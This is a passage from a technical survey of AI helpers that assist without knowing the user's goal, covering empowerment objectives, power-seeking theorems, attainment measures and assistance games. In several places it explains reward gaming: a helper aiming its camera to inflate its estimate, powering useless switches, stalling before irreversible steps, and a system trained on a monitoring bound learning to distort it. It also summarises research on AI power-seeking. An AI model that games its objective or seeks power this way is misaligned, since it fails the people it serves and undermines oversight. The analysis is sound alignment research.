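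AvE's score is only a stand-in for empowerment because it measures how widely outcomes spread, regardless of the cause. On the floor that throws the recipient about, the simulations end in four different cells, so the score is 2 bits even though the recipient has no influence. Using variance to measure the spread adds another distortion. A recipient that can reach only two cells, ten steps apart, has a position variance of 25, while one that can reach any of nine cells in a row has far more options but a variance of only 6.7. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their variance score assumes the noise is weak and equal everywhere.

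Large environments cause more trouble, because random simulation almost never produces a purposeful sequence of actions. Suppose the recipient has six possible actions and needs a particular sequence of six to put an onion in a pot. A random simulation produces that sequence once in 46,656 attempts on average, so a batch of 1,000 simulations has about a 98 per cent chance of missing it entirely. The score then reflects how freely the recipient could move around the kitchen, but hardly ever whether it could cook.

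### Learning the influence from experience

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduces Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), a method that needs no simulator. The helper learns from recorded play which states tend to follow which actions, and receives a reward when the recipient's action affects which states follow.

ESR trains three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation. Here, s is the current state, a is the recipient's action, b is the helper's action and g is a later state.

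- φ(s, a, b) represents the current situation, including what the recipient does.
- φ′(s, b) represents the same situation without the recipient's action.
- ψ(g) represents the later state.

The inner product of two representations, written with a dot, multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Training makes φ(s, a, b) · ψ(g) large when g is likely to follow the situation and small when it is not.

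It does this with a contrastive loss, which works like a matching exercise. The algorithm draws a batch of N moments from the record, along with a state that followed each of them. It then scores every moment against every later state in the batch. With xᵢ for the representation of moment i and yᵢ for that of its true sequel, training maximises the sum over i of

log [exp(xᵢ · yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ)].

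The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true sequel. If the true sequel scores 3 and three false ones score 0, the fraction is 0.87, and training pushes it towards 1. A second term trains the network to find the right moment for each sequel, and the algorithm repeats all of this with φ′ in place of φ.

To match well, the network has to learn how much more often g follows this situation than it turns up in general. Once training has converged, apart from constants,

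φ(s, a, b) · ψ(g) = log [P(g | s, a, b) / P(g)]

φ′(s, b) · ψ(g) = log [P(g | s, b) / P(g)].

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels P(g), which leaves the helper's reward:

r = (φ(s, a, b) − φ′(s, b)) · ψ(g) = log [P(g | s, a, b) / P(g | s, b)].

The reward compares the probability of the later state given the recipient's action with its probability when the action is unknown. If the recipient uses the left of two doors 90 per cent of the time, the helper receives log₂ (1 / 0.9) = 0.15 bits when it goes left and log₂ (1 / 0.1) = 3.32 bits when it goes right. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits, which equals the recipient's effective empowerment. If both doors are locked, the recipient stays where it is whatever it tries, so both probabilities are 1 and the helper receives nothing.

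The helper learns in a loop.

1. The helper and the recipient act together for an episode, and the algorithm stores the states and both agents' actions.
2. The algorithm updates the three networks with the contrastive loss.
3. It computes the reward r for the stored moments, using states that came later in the record.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, updates the helper's policy to collect more of this reward over time, and the loop starts again.

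The last step lets the helper give up some reward now to put the recipient in a better position later. On the obstacle grid, a helper that considered only how empowering its immediate action was did far worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9. Leaving the helper's own action out of φ and φ′ also hurt performance, especially on the harder grids. The researchers suggest that including the action reduces noise in the estimate because the networks no longer have to infer it.

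### Blocks and kitchens

The first test reused AvE's grid, on which the recipient walks to a goal and the helper moves blocks. The original version has 2 blocks, and the researchers added versions with 5, 7 and 10. Adding blocks makes the problem much larger, since a five-by-five grid has 300 ways to place 2 blocks and about 3.3 million ways to place 10.

With 2 blocks, ESR and AvE earned the recipient similar rewards, though AvE reached them sooner. With more blocks, ESR did significantly better, while AvE did worse than a helper that moved at random. Two helpers that tried to infer the recipient's goal or reward function also failed on all but the easiest version, even though one of them had a model of how the environment works.

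The second test used Overcooked, a cooperative video game that researchers have adapted as a benchmark for teamwork. Two cooks fetch ingredients, cook them and serve dishes, and they get in each other's way if they coordinate badly. The recipient followed a fixed policy trained to imitate play. The helper saw the kitchen as an image-like grid and could carry ingredients and dishes. The table shows the average reward on three kitchen layouts.

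| Layout | ESR | Random helper | Reward inference | AvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 59.36 | 60.33 | 36.71 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 6.02 | 5.96 | 5.69 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 69.26 | 39.24 | 5.13 |

ESR had the best score in all three kitchens, and beat the random helper by 21, 40 and 32 per cent. The random helper is a stronger baseline than it may seem, since it matched or beat reward inference in the coordination ring and the cramped room, and beat AvE everywhere. In the cramped room, the recipient evidently managed well with a partner that gave little deliberate help, so AvE's score of 5.13 suggests that its helper got in the way. ESR scored 91.33 in that room, but its lead over AvE reflects AvE's failure more than ESR's help. The comparison also lacks a supervised baseline, which would show how much room for improvement remained.

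One episode in the coordination ring shows how the reward leads the ESR helper to let the recipient decide which dish comes next. The kitchen had two pots, one nearly full. The helper waited until the recipient put an onion in the empty pot, then added another to the same pot. Finishing the fuller pot might have produced a dish sooner, but following up the recipient's action made that action matter more.

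### What ESR requires

ESR requires access to the recipient's actions and assumes that both agents share one state space, with no private observations. The helper may still behave well in many cases where this assumption doesn't hold, but *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns of problems if the helper can restrict what it observes. For instance, a robot could turn its camera towards the one shelf that the recipient controls completely, which would raise its estimate of the recipient's influence without making the recipient better off.

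The helper learns by trial and error alongside the recipient. An untrained helper pushes blocks around at random and learns only afterwards which moves shut the recipient in. This is harmless in a simulator, but few people would accept it in their homes. A method that learned from existing records would avoid the problem. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from a fixed dataset, though for a single agent exploring on its own rather than for a helper.

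### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

Language models let researchers apply the idea to much larger state spaces. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates the effective empowerment of these agents from the text of their interactions, and Ellis and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with how well the agents do their tasks. Empowerment in that work measures an agent's own ability. Ellis and colleagues used it to develop Empower, a method for training a coding assistant to help someone else.

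The state is the program written so far. The assistant suggests a continuation, which the programmer accepts or rejects before typing more. A good suggestion should cover text the programmer would have written anyway and stop at the next real decision. If it goes further, the programmer has to check and repair code built on a wrong guess.

Empower prepares its training examples from finished programs, with no ratings and no live interaction.

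1. It takes a program and cuts it at a random point.
2. A language model estimates how probable the next stretch of the program is, given the text before the cut. This model does not see the description of the programming problem.
3. Empower keeps the longest stretch whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold that the designer picks.
4. The assistant learns to produce that stretch and then stop.

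With η = 0.32, the cut-off is a probability of 0.80. If the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.6, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.89 and 0.54, so the suggestion ends after the third token. Entropy limits effective empowerment. A predictable token has low entropy, so the programmer exerts little influence by typing it and loses little by leaving it to the assistant. The method assumes that programmers gain influence when they reach decisions sooner. Unlike ESR, it does not measure how a suggestion changes their later influence.

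In the main experiments, another language model played the programmer. It wrote up to ten tokens at a time, for at most 50 rounds, on 554 competitive programming problems. The assistants learned from 4,138 programs written by the same kind of simulated programmer. Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to continue programs for a fixed or random number of tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

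| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower came first in every pairing, though its 2-point lead in the fifth row is about the size of the standard errors. The comparison with fixed-length training is informative because those assistants learned from the same programs and differed mainly in where they stopped. But the simulated programmers are larger models than their assistants, and none of the comparisons include a programmer working alone. Some of Empower's advantage may therefore come from disturbing the programmer less rather than from adding anything the programmer lacked.

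The study with 18 people supports the same conclusion. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random, and participants didn't know which was which. One assistant used Empower with a looser threshold, η = 4. The other was the same model without Empower training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

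| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These figures imply that participants accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. They still preferred Empower, probably because it interrupted them less and left them less to repair. Empower's suggestions seemed more relevant to 61 per cent of participants, but in a group of 18 that could easily be chance. The published results cover preference and editing, so they don't show whether Empower helped anyone solve the problem. Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to work for writing and for agents that take a predictable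 action on the user's behalf, but they tested it only on competitive programming.

### Influence over things that don't matter

Empower treats every unpredictable token as a decision worth leaving to the programmer. An even choice between two variable names counts as 1 bit, the same as an even choice between two algorithms. Other empowerment objectives also ignore how much a choice matters, so a helper that pursues them hard enough can end up giving the recipient more trivial choices.

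Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a worst case for a helper that maximises the recipient's empowerment. The recipient has three steps and one of four goals. The helper can either make the controls for the goals work or switch on seven toggles that affect nothing the recipient cares about. With the toggles, the recipient can flip one or do nothing at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the goal controls, it can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. The helper therefore switches on the toggles, and the recipient never reaches its goal, although it would reach it every time with the goal controls. Adding toggles or steps can make the gap in empowerment arbitrarily large.

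Effective empowerment would avoid this mistake, because a recipient that cares only about its goals leaves the toggles alone. But it relies on mutual information, which measures how much the outcome depends on the recipient's actions, not whether the recipient gets what it wants. Suppose the recipient has two possible goals, and its controls deliver the one it pursues 90 per cent of the time and otherwise do nothing useful. The outcome then carries 0.9 bits of information about which goal the recipient was pursuing. If someone swaps the controls and the recipient keeps using them as before, it never achieves its goal, yet the outcome still carries 0.9 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) similarly criticizes the original measure for leaving out whether people attain their goals and how limited their rationality is.

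Designers can narrow the problem by choosing which parts of the environment count. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained single agents to seek states of high potential empowerment, estimated from the number of distinct skills an agent could carry out from each state. In Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game, the agents learned to make tools and to build shelters at night when enemies appeared. The paper defined empowerment over the agent's inventory alone. If it had included health and hunger, an agent could have scored well by learning to control its health precisely, including how to lower it. A designer who made the same choice for a helper would not need to know the recipient's goal, but would need to know what the recipient's goals are likely to involve.

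## When help without the goal is enough

The case for goal-agnostic help, in which the helper neither knows nor estimates the recipient's goal, rests on three claims: more options are useful for most goals, a helper that raises the recipient's choice or empowerment gives it more useful options, and the recipient will take a useful option when it has one. Theorists have proved versions of the first two claims, and the assumptions in their proofs show where such help can go wrong.

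### Most reward functions favour open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether AI systems would tend to gather power for themselves. Their mathematics covers any agent that acts optimally in a Markov decision process, so it also applies to a recipient. They define an agent's power in state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)],

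where R is a reward function drawn from some distribution and V*(s, R) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect from s under R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's present state, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of one step's reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has power 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, and with three states it has 3/4.

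A simple fork shows why having more options tends to help the recipient. The left corridor leads to one room and the right corridor to two. The recipient will stay in whichever room it picks, and the rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1 points in some order. The best room is on the right in four of the six possible orders. The right can never be favoured in fewer orders than the left, because swapping the points of the left room with those of one room on the right turns any order that favours the left into one that favours the right.

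The general theorem needs the same symmetry. Suppose the agent can reach one part of the environment only through action a and another only through action b, and that swapping states in pairs turns everything it could do after b into something it could do after a. Then, for any reward function and discount factor, a is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the reward function as b is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the companion result, that states with more options have more power, and stresses that it holds whatever the agent's initial beliefs about reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share of rearrangements from a half to three quarters in one small environment, and shows that the tendency to seek power grows with the number of symmetries.

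If the distribution of reward functions matches the helper's beliefs about the recipient's goal, the recipient's power is the average reward per step that an optimal recipient could earn from there on. Raising that power is the best a helper can do without knowing the goal.

### A particular recipient may be in the minority

In the theorem, "most" means most rearrangements of a reward function, with each given the same weight. In practice, some rearrangements are more likely than others, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If nine people in ten at the fork want the coffee machine in the left room, a helper that keeps the right corridor clear because it leads to two rooms serves one person in ten. Even if all rearrangements were equally likely, an action that suits most goals would not help a recipient whose one fixed goal it doesn't suit.

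A helper that adds options without removing any cannot make an optimal recipient worse off, whatever the recipient's goal. If the helper clears the right corridor and leaves the left one open, the recipient can still do everything it could do before, so its best option is at least as good as it was. The symmetry argument matters only when the helper has to remove some options to add others.

An action that leads to more power can also be worse for most goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a step north leads to a state with power 3/4 and a step north-east leads to one with power 2/3. Yet for reward functions drawn at random, north is optimal only a third of the time. This can happen because power is an average, and an action can be better on average but worse for most reward functions.

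The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues note that some policy has a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that person has the power to win the lottery. In one of their example environments, one branch leads to two end states that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of a huge number. An optimal agent has more power in the branch with three end states. An agent that learns by exploring will almost certainly never find the two exact actions, so it does better in the other branch. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually follow for each reward function. A helper using this definition would need a model of the recipient.

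### A bound between empowerment and reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tries to prove that raising effective empowerment helps the recipient. It describes its theorem as the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. Let E be the recipient's effective empowerment, summed over time with discounting and measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Let J be the recipient's average total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then

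√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where β is the recipient's Boltzmann rationality and e is about 2.718. Rearranged, J is at least (e/β)√E. With β = 10 and E = 0.04 nats, the recipient's average reward is at least 0.054.

The theorem assumes that

- the recipient is Boltzmann-rational;
- its reward function is equally likely to be any way of spreading a fixed amount of reward over the states;
- for some pair of policies, the recipient has a chance of reaching every state;
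- the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, so the horizon is very long.

The result is a lower bound, so a helper that raises E raises the guaranteed average reward but not necessarily the actual one. If E goes from 0.01 to 0.04 nats at β = 10, the guaranteed average rises from 0.027 to 0.054, but the actual average could fall from 0.6 to 0.5. J is also an average over all reward functions, so the bound need not hold for a recipient with a particular one. According to the paper, if some states are more commonly wanted than others, the argument needs a correction in their favour. To make that correction, a designer would have to know something about what recipients want.

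The long horizon is also a problem, because the proof relies on the sampled future state being so far off that the recipient's current action no longer affects it. The action still carries information about that state, but only because it is a clue to the recipient's goal, which determines where the recipient will spend its time. This information therefore doesn't measure the recipient's influence over the future, which a helper is supposed to increase.

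When total reward is scaled to between 0 and 1, each action also matters very little over a long horizon. At γ = 0.999, a mistake that loses ten steps of the highest possible reward lowers the total by about 0.01. A recipient with β = 10 would then choose the right action over the mistake only 52.5 per cent of the time. As γ approaches 1, the recipient acts almost at random and its effective empowerment approaches zero. In that limit, the theorem guarantees only that J is not negative. The success of the obstacle-grid experiments supports the method, but they did not test the theorem because they used γ = 0.9.

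### Adding up the goals a recipient could attain

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham build their measure from success itself, which avoids the gap between influence and success. They start with a list of candidate goals, each defined as the set of states in which it counts as achieved. A goal's attainment, C, is the probability that the recipient would achieve the goal if it tried, discounted for delay. Attainment is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the discount factor γ times the average attainment one step later, given how the recipient acts when it has that goal and how the helper acts without knowing the goal.

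The recipient's power in this sense is

log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms. One is that a goal nobody can reach should add nothing. Another is that reliable control of a few goals should count for more than unreliable control of many, which forces the exponent ζ to be above 1. They recommend 2. With that value, a recipient that can bring about any of k outcomes at will has log₂ k bits of power. If each outcome instead happens with probability 1/k whatever the recipient does, it has −log₂ k bits, the mirror image.

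For four candidate goals and ζ = 2, the measure works out as follows.

| Attainment of the four goals | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 2.06 | 1.04 bits |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | −2 bits |

Two certain goals beat four coin tosses by a whole bit. With ζ = 1 they would tie.

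Extra options can lower a recipient's power, because attainment depends on how the recipient actually behaves. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational recipient with β = 2 chooses from a menu on which exactly one item fulfils each goal. The item that fulfils its goal is worth 1 to it, and every other item is worth 0. With six items, it picks the right one 60 per cent of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With 50 items, it does so 13 per cent of the time and has −0.22 bits of power, although its empowerment rises from 2.58 to 5.64 bits. Heitzig and Potham show that power is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, which is 6.4 here.

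The helper doesn't need to know the recipient's goal, but it does need a list of candidate goals and a model of how the recipient would pursue each one. Heitzig and Potham warn that the list can distort the result if some goals come in more variations than others. Suppose someone lists "tea" eight times, once for each mug in the cupboard, and lists heating, light and the front door once each. A helper that can get only one set of controls working scores 3 bits for making tea possible in any mug, but only 1.58 bits for making heating, light and the door work together. The paper contains no experiments and leaves developing and testing methods for large environments to later work.

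### A chain from attainment to empowerment

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected this measure to empowerment. In their model, a recipient has one of N goals, each equally likely, and pursues it for a fixed number of steps. The helper acts without knowing the goal. The states the recipient passes through form a trajectory, and four quantities, all in bits, always come in the same order:

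floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

Goal revelation is the mutual information between the recipient's goal and the trajectory. It measures how much an observer would learn about the goal by watching the whole episode. With N possible goals, it cannot exceed log₂ N bits, which is 2 bits for four goals.

The floor follows from a guessing game. The observer guesses that the recipient wanted whichever goal the trajectory achieved. If recipients attain their goals 90 per cent of the time, the guess is right at least 90 per cent of the time, and a trajectory that supports such good guesses must carry a certain amount of information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum:

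floor = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1).

With ζ = 1, c is the average attainment, and h(c) is the entropy of a coin flip that lands heads with probability c. For four goals, the floor is 2 bits when c = 1, 1.37 bits when c = 0.9, 0.21 bits when c = 0.5, and zero when c = 0.25, the attainment expected from blind guessing. A higher exponent lowers both c and the floor. The derivation requires that no trajectory achieves two goals at once.

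Directed information measures how much the recipient's actions shape the trajectory. At each step, it is the information that the actions so far provide about the next state, beyond what the earlier states provide. Ordinary mutual information would also count the recipient's reactions to what it sees. Because the goal can affect the world only through the recipient's actions, the trajectory cannot contain more information about the goal than the directed information from actions to states.

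Empowerment is the maximum directed information that any way of acting could produce, so the directed information produced by the recipient's actual behavior can't exceed it. This version of empowerment covers the whole trajectory and lets the recipient react as it goes, so it is never smaller than the version Klyubin and colleagues defined.

### Why the bounds run only one way

A helper that maximises the floor also raises the guaranteed minimum of every quantity to its right. Maximising empowerment does not guarantee this for attainment. For example, a recipient at a control panel may want light, heat, tea or an open door, and it gets one move.

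| Panel | Attainment of each goal | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four working buttons | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four working buttons, recipient presses at random | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Four buttons with their wires crossed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four dead buttons and ten switches that do nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The ten switches work like the useless toggles in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' worst case. The recipient can set all ten in its one move, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, or 10 bits, but none of them produces light, heat, tea or an open door. The four buttons produce all four but give only 2 bits, so a helper that maximised empowerment and could power only one set would power the switches. The recipient could use the switches to signal which of the four goals it has, but that would take only 2 bits,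 and the buttons it needs would still have no power.

A helper that maximised Heitzig and Potham's measure would power the buttons, provided the list of goals is right. Heitzig and Potham consider doing without a list by treating every possible state as a goal. On this panel, every arrangement of the switches would then count as a goal, so the helper would power the switches again. To avoid this, someone has to know that nobody wants the switches in a particular arrangement.

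Crossing the wires affects goal revelation in the same way that swapping the controls affected effective empowerment. Suppose the light button turns on the heating, the heating button makes tea, the tea button opens the door and the door button turns on the light, but the recipient keeps pressing the button labelled with what it wants. An observer who knows the wiring can still infer the recipient's goal from the result, so goal revelation remains 2 bits, while attainment falls from 1 to 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this happens to any measure that ignores which outcome belongs to which goal, and the measures of choice also ignore it. A helper trained on such a measure has no incentive to cross or uncross the wires.

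A recipient that worked out the new wiring could get what it wanted by pressing different buttons, so the example applies only to recipients that can't or don't adapt. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) met a mild form of the problem in their work on assistive interfaces, where shuffling the keys doesn't change how much information the commands carry about the results. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Reddy's team added a term to the objective because they assumed that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive.

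Directed information and goal revelation differ for the random presser in the table, because its presses determine what happens but have nothing to do with its goal. In general, directed information equals goal revelation plus the information the recipient's actions carry for reasons unrelated to its goal, such as exploration or mistakes.

### How far the measures agree in random environments

Worst cases don't show how often they occur. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also computed the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each. In every state, the recipient had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Each outcome was a candidate goal, and the probabilities linking actions to outcomes were random. The recipient always took the action most likely to achieve its goal.

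The order held in all 50,000 states, with empowerment averaging 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The outcomes left some uncertainty about the goal, mostly because of chance in the environment. Only a small part of it came from two goals sharing the same best action, which happened in a third of the states.

A helper uses the measures to choose which states to steer toward, so how they rank states matters most. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The third column below converts τ into the chance that two measures agree on which of two states is better.

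| Measures compared | Kendall's τ | Agree on a pair of states | Agree on the best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.619 | 81% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.581 | 79% | not reported |

Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2 per cent of the time, so these are strong correlations. When the measures disagreed on the best state, they were still close. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. In such environments, a helper that used empowerment as its guide would usually improve attainment too.

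But the design left out both of the ways the control panel can fail. There were no useless switches, because every outcome was something the recipient might want, and the recipient knew what each action did. Agreement between empowerment and goal revelation also weakened as environments grew: τ fell from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. A kitchen or a codebase has far more states than that, and most of the differences between them don't matter to anyone.

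Attainment is difficult to measure outside a simulation, because a recipient pursues one goal at a time and nobody sees how it would have done with the others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore give another lower bound on goal revelation, which an operator can compute from logs. It uses the share of episodes in which the recipient achieved the goal it was pursuing, P, and the share it would achieve by chance, Q. If there are ten candidate goals and an average episode happens to achieve two of them, Q is 0.2. The bound is

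P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)].

The bound is 1.2 bits when P = 0.8, and it allows for episodes that achieve several goals at once. But it is also positive when P is below Q. When P = 0.05, recipients do worse than chance and the bound is still 0.14 bits, so an operator has to check that P is larger than Q. The logs also have to record what each recipient was trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound for monitoring only, since a system trained to raise it would learn to distort it.

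### Goals that use up options

Some recipients want something that leaves them with fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer holiday choices, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason.

A grid version shows how large the incentive can be. The recipient is in a hall of nine cells and wants to enter a one-cell room whose door will lock behind it. It has up to log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of entropic choice at each step while it stays in the hall with the door blocked, and none once it is in the room. With γ = 0.9, a helper that blocks the door permanently can earn up to 3.17/(1 − 0.9) = 31.7 bits, while a helper that leaves the door clear earns at most about 9 bits if the recipient goes in after three steps. A longer horizon fixed the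 problem when a helper blocked a corridor that the recipient could walk back out of, but it doesn't help here because the recipient can never leave the room.

Attainment handles this case better. If the helper blocks the door permanently, the attainment of "be in the room" drops to zero, so the recipient's power falls too. But the helper still has a reason to stall. Suppose the recipient can choose among four such rooms, which gives it 2 bits of power until it commits to one. With a discount of 0.99 per step, making it wait one more step reduces its power by 0.03 bits but keeps all four choices open. Heitzig and Potham expect a helper built on their measure to delay irreversible steps and ask for confirmation but eventually comply, because a goal the helper never lets the recipient reach adds nothing to the recipient's power.

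### Conditions a designer can check

Goal-agnostic help should be enough when these conditions hold:

- The help adds options and removes none. A designer can compare which states the recipient could reach, and how soon, with and without the help.
- The same help is best, or tied for best, for every plausible goal. A designer can list the goals and work out the best help for each. If the answer never changes, knowing the goal would make no difference.
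- The measure counts only outcomes that some recipient might want. Adding a useless switch to the simulation should leave the helper's reward unchanged.
- The recipient knows what its options do and can pick the right one from the number it has. For a Boltzmann-rational recipient, a menu much longer than e^β − 1 items does more harm than good when ζ = 2.
- The recipient can reverse its choices within the horizon over which the helper measures them.

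Any of these signs suggests that it is not enough:

- The helper's reward rises during training, but test recipients with known goals do not attain them more often.
- Recipients start tasks normally and get stuck just before an irreversible last step.
- An observer can easily tell what the recipient wants, and the recipient keeps failing to get it.
- Recipients achieve the goals they pursue no more often than chance would.
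- Two plausible goals call for incompatible help, as when the helper can hold open only one of two doors. It then has to ask which one the recipient wants, or estimate the goal and decide how sure it must be before acting.

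## Inferring the goal from behaviour

A helper that can hold open only one of two doors may be able to tell which one the recipient wants by watching the recipient move. The usual method is inverse planning, which means working backwards from the observed actions to goals that would explain them. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a whole reward function, searching for one under which the observed behaviour would be optimal or close to it.

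### Updating on each action

The helper starts with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each. Whenever the recipient acts, the helper works out how likely that action would be under each goal, multiplies the goal's probability by the result, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new probabilities are called the posterior. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, use this rule in the form

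P(g | s, a) ∝ P(a | g, s) P(g),

where a is everything the recipient has done so far, s is the series of states in which it did it, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Here g is the goal, but it can also include beliefs, such as where the recipient thinks the plates are.

Suppose the recipient is in a hall with a door at each end, and the helper gives each door a prior probability of 0.5 of being the goal. At each step, the recipient moves left with probability 0.7 if it wants the left door and 0.3 if it wants the right one. (A Boltzmann-rational recipient with β = 10 behaves this way if the better step is worth about 0.085 more than the other.) After one step to the left, the posterior probability that it wants the left door is 0.70. After two it is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84, and after three it is 0.93.

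### How sure the helper has to be

Suppose holding the left door is worth 10 if the recipient wants that door and −20 if it doesn't, because the recipient then has to wait while the helper crosses the hall. Clearing the floor is worth 4 whichever door the recipient wants. If the recipient wants the left door with probability p, holding it is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 4 only if p is above 0.8.

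| Steps to the left | Posterior for the left door | Tailored help | Generic help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 7.8 | 4 |

The helper should therefore clear the floor until it has seen two more steps to the left than to the right. A step to the right cancels one to the left, so only the difference counts. If its model of the recipient is accurate, the helper will then pick the wrong door about one time in six.

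The threshold of 0.8 applies when the helper has to decide now. If it could watch one more step without penalty, it would hold the door if that step also went left and clear the floor otherwise, which would raise the expected value from 5.3 to 6.4. Waiting is worthwhile unless a one-step delay lowers the expected value by more than about 1.1.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build uncertainty about the recipient's goal into the helper's objective. In their game, now usually called an assistance game, a parameter θ stands for what only the recipient knows about the shared reward. Both agents know the prior over θ. The helper tries to maximise the recipient's actual reward, averaged over its beliefs about θ, so it has an incentive to learn about θ without a separate bonus for doing so.

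Helping another agent achieve its goal differs from copying its inferred reward function. A robot that works out that its owner wants coffee should bring the owner coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Kleine Büning and colleagues add that copying the other agent's behaviour may not help either, because good cooperation can require the two agents to do entirely different tasks.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the helper's posterior over θ, so the helper doesn't need to remember the whole history. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent that can't see part of the state. A grid with 100 positions and 20 possible goals gives 2,000 hidden states, which is manageable.

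The number of joint plans is much harder to manage. A solver has to consider every rule that assigns the recipient an action for each possible θ. With 5 actions and 20 goals, there are 5²⁰ such rules, or about 95 trillion, for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the recipient knows θ and everything the helper knows. The method also works for recipients that are not perfectly rational.

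### Building a house without the plans

Published assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The recipient sees the blueprint of a house, but the helper sees only the blocks and what the recipient does. Both gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

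Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a policy directly from reward. Early guesses about the house are mostly wrong and lose points, so the helper learned to build almost nothing. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each location and what the recipient will do next. A tree search then uses those predictions to simulate sequences of actions and pick a good one. During training, the algorithm corrects the network's predictions against the true blueprints, but the tests use houses the network has never seen.

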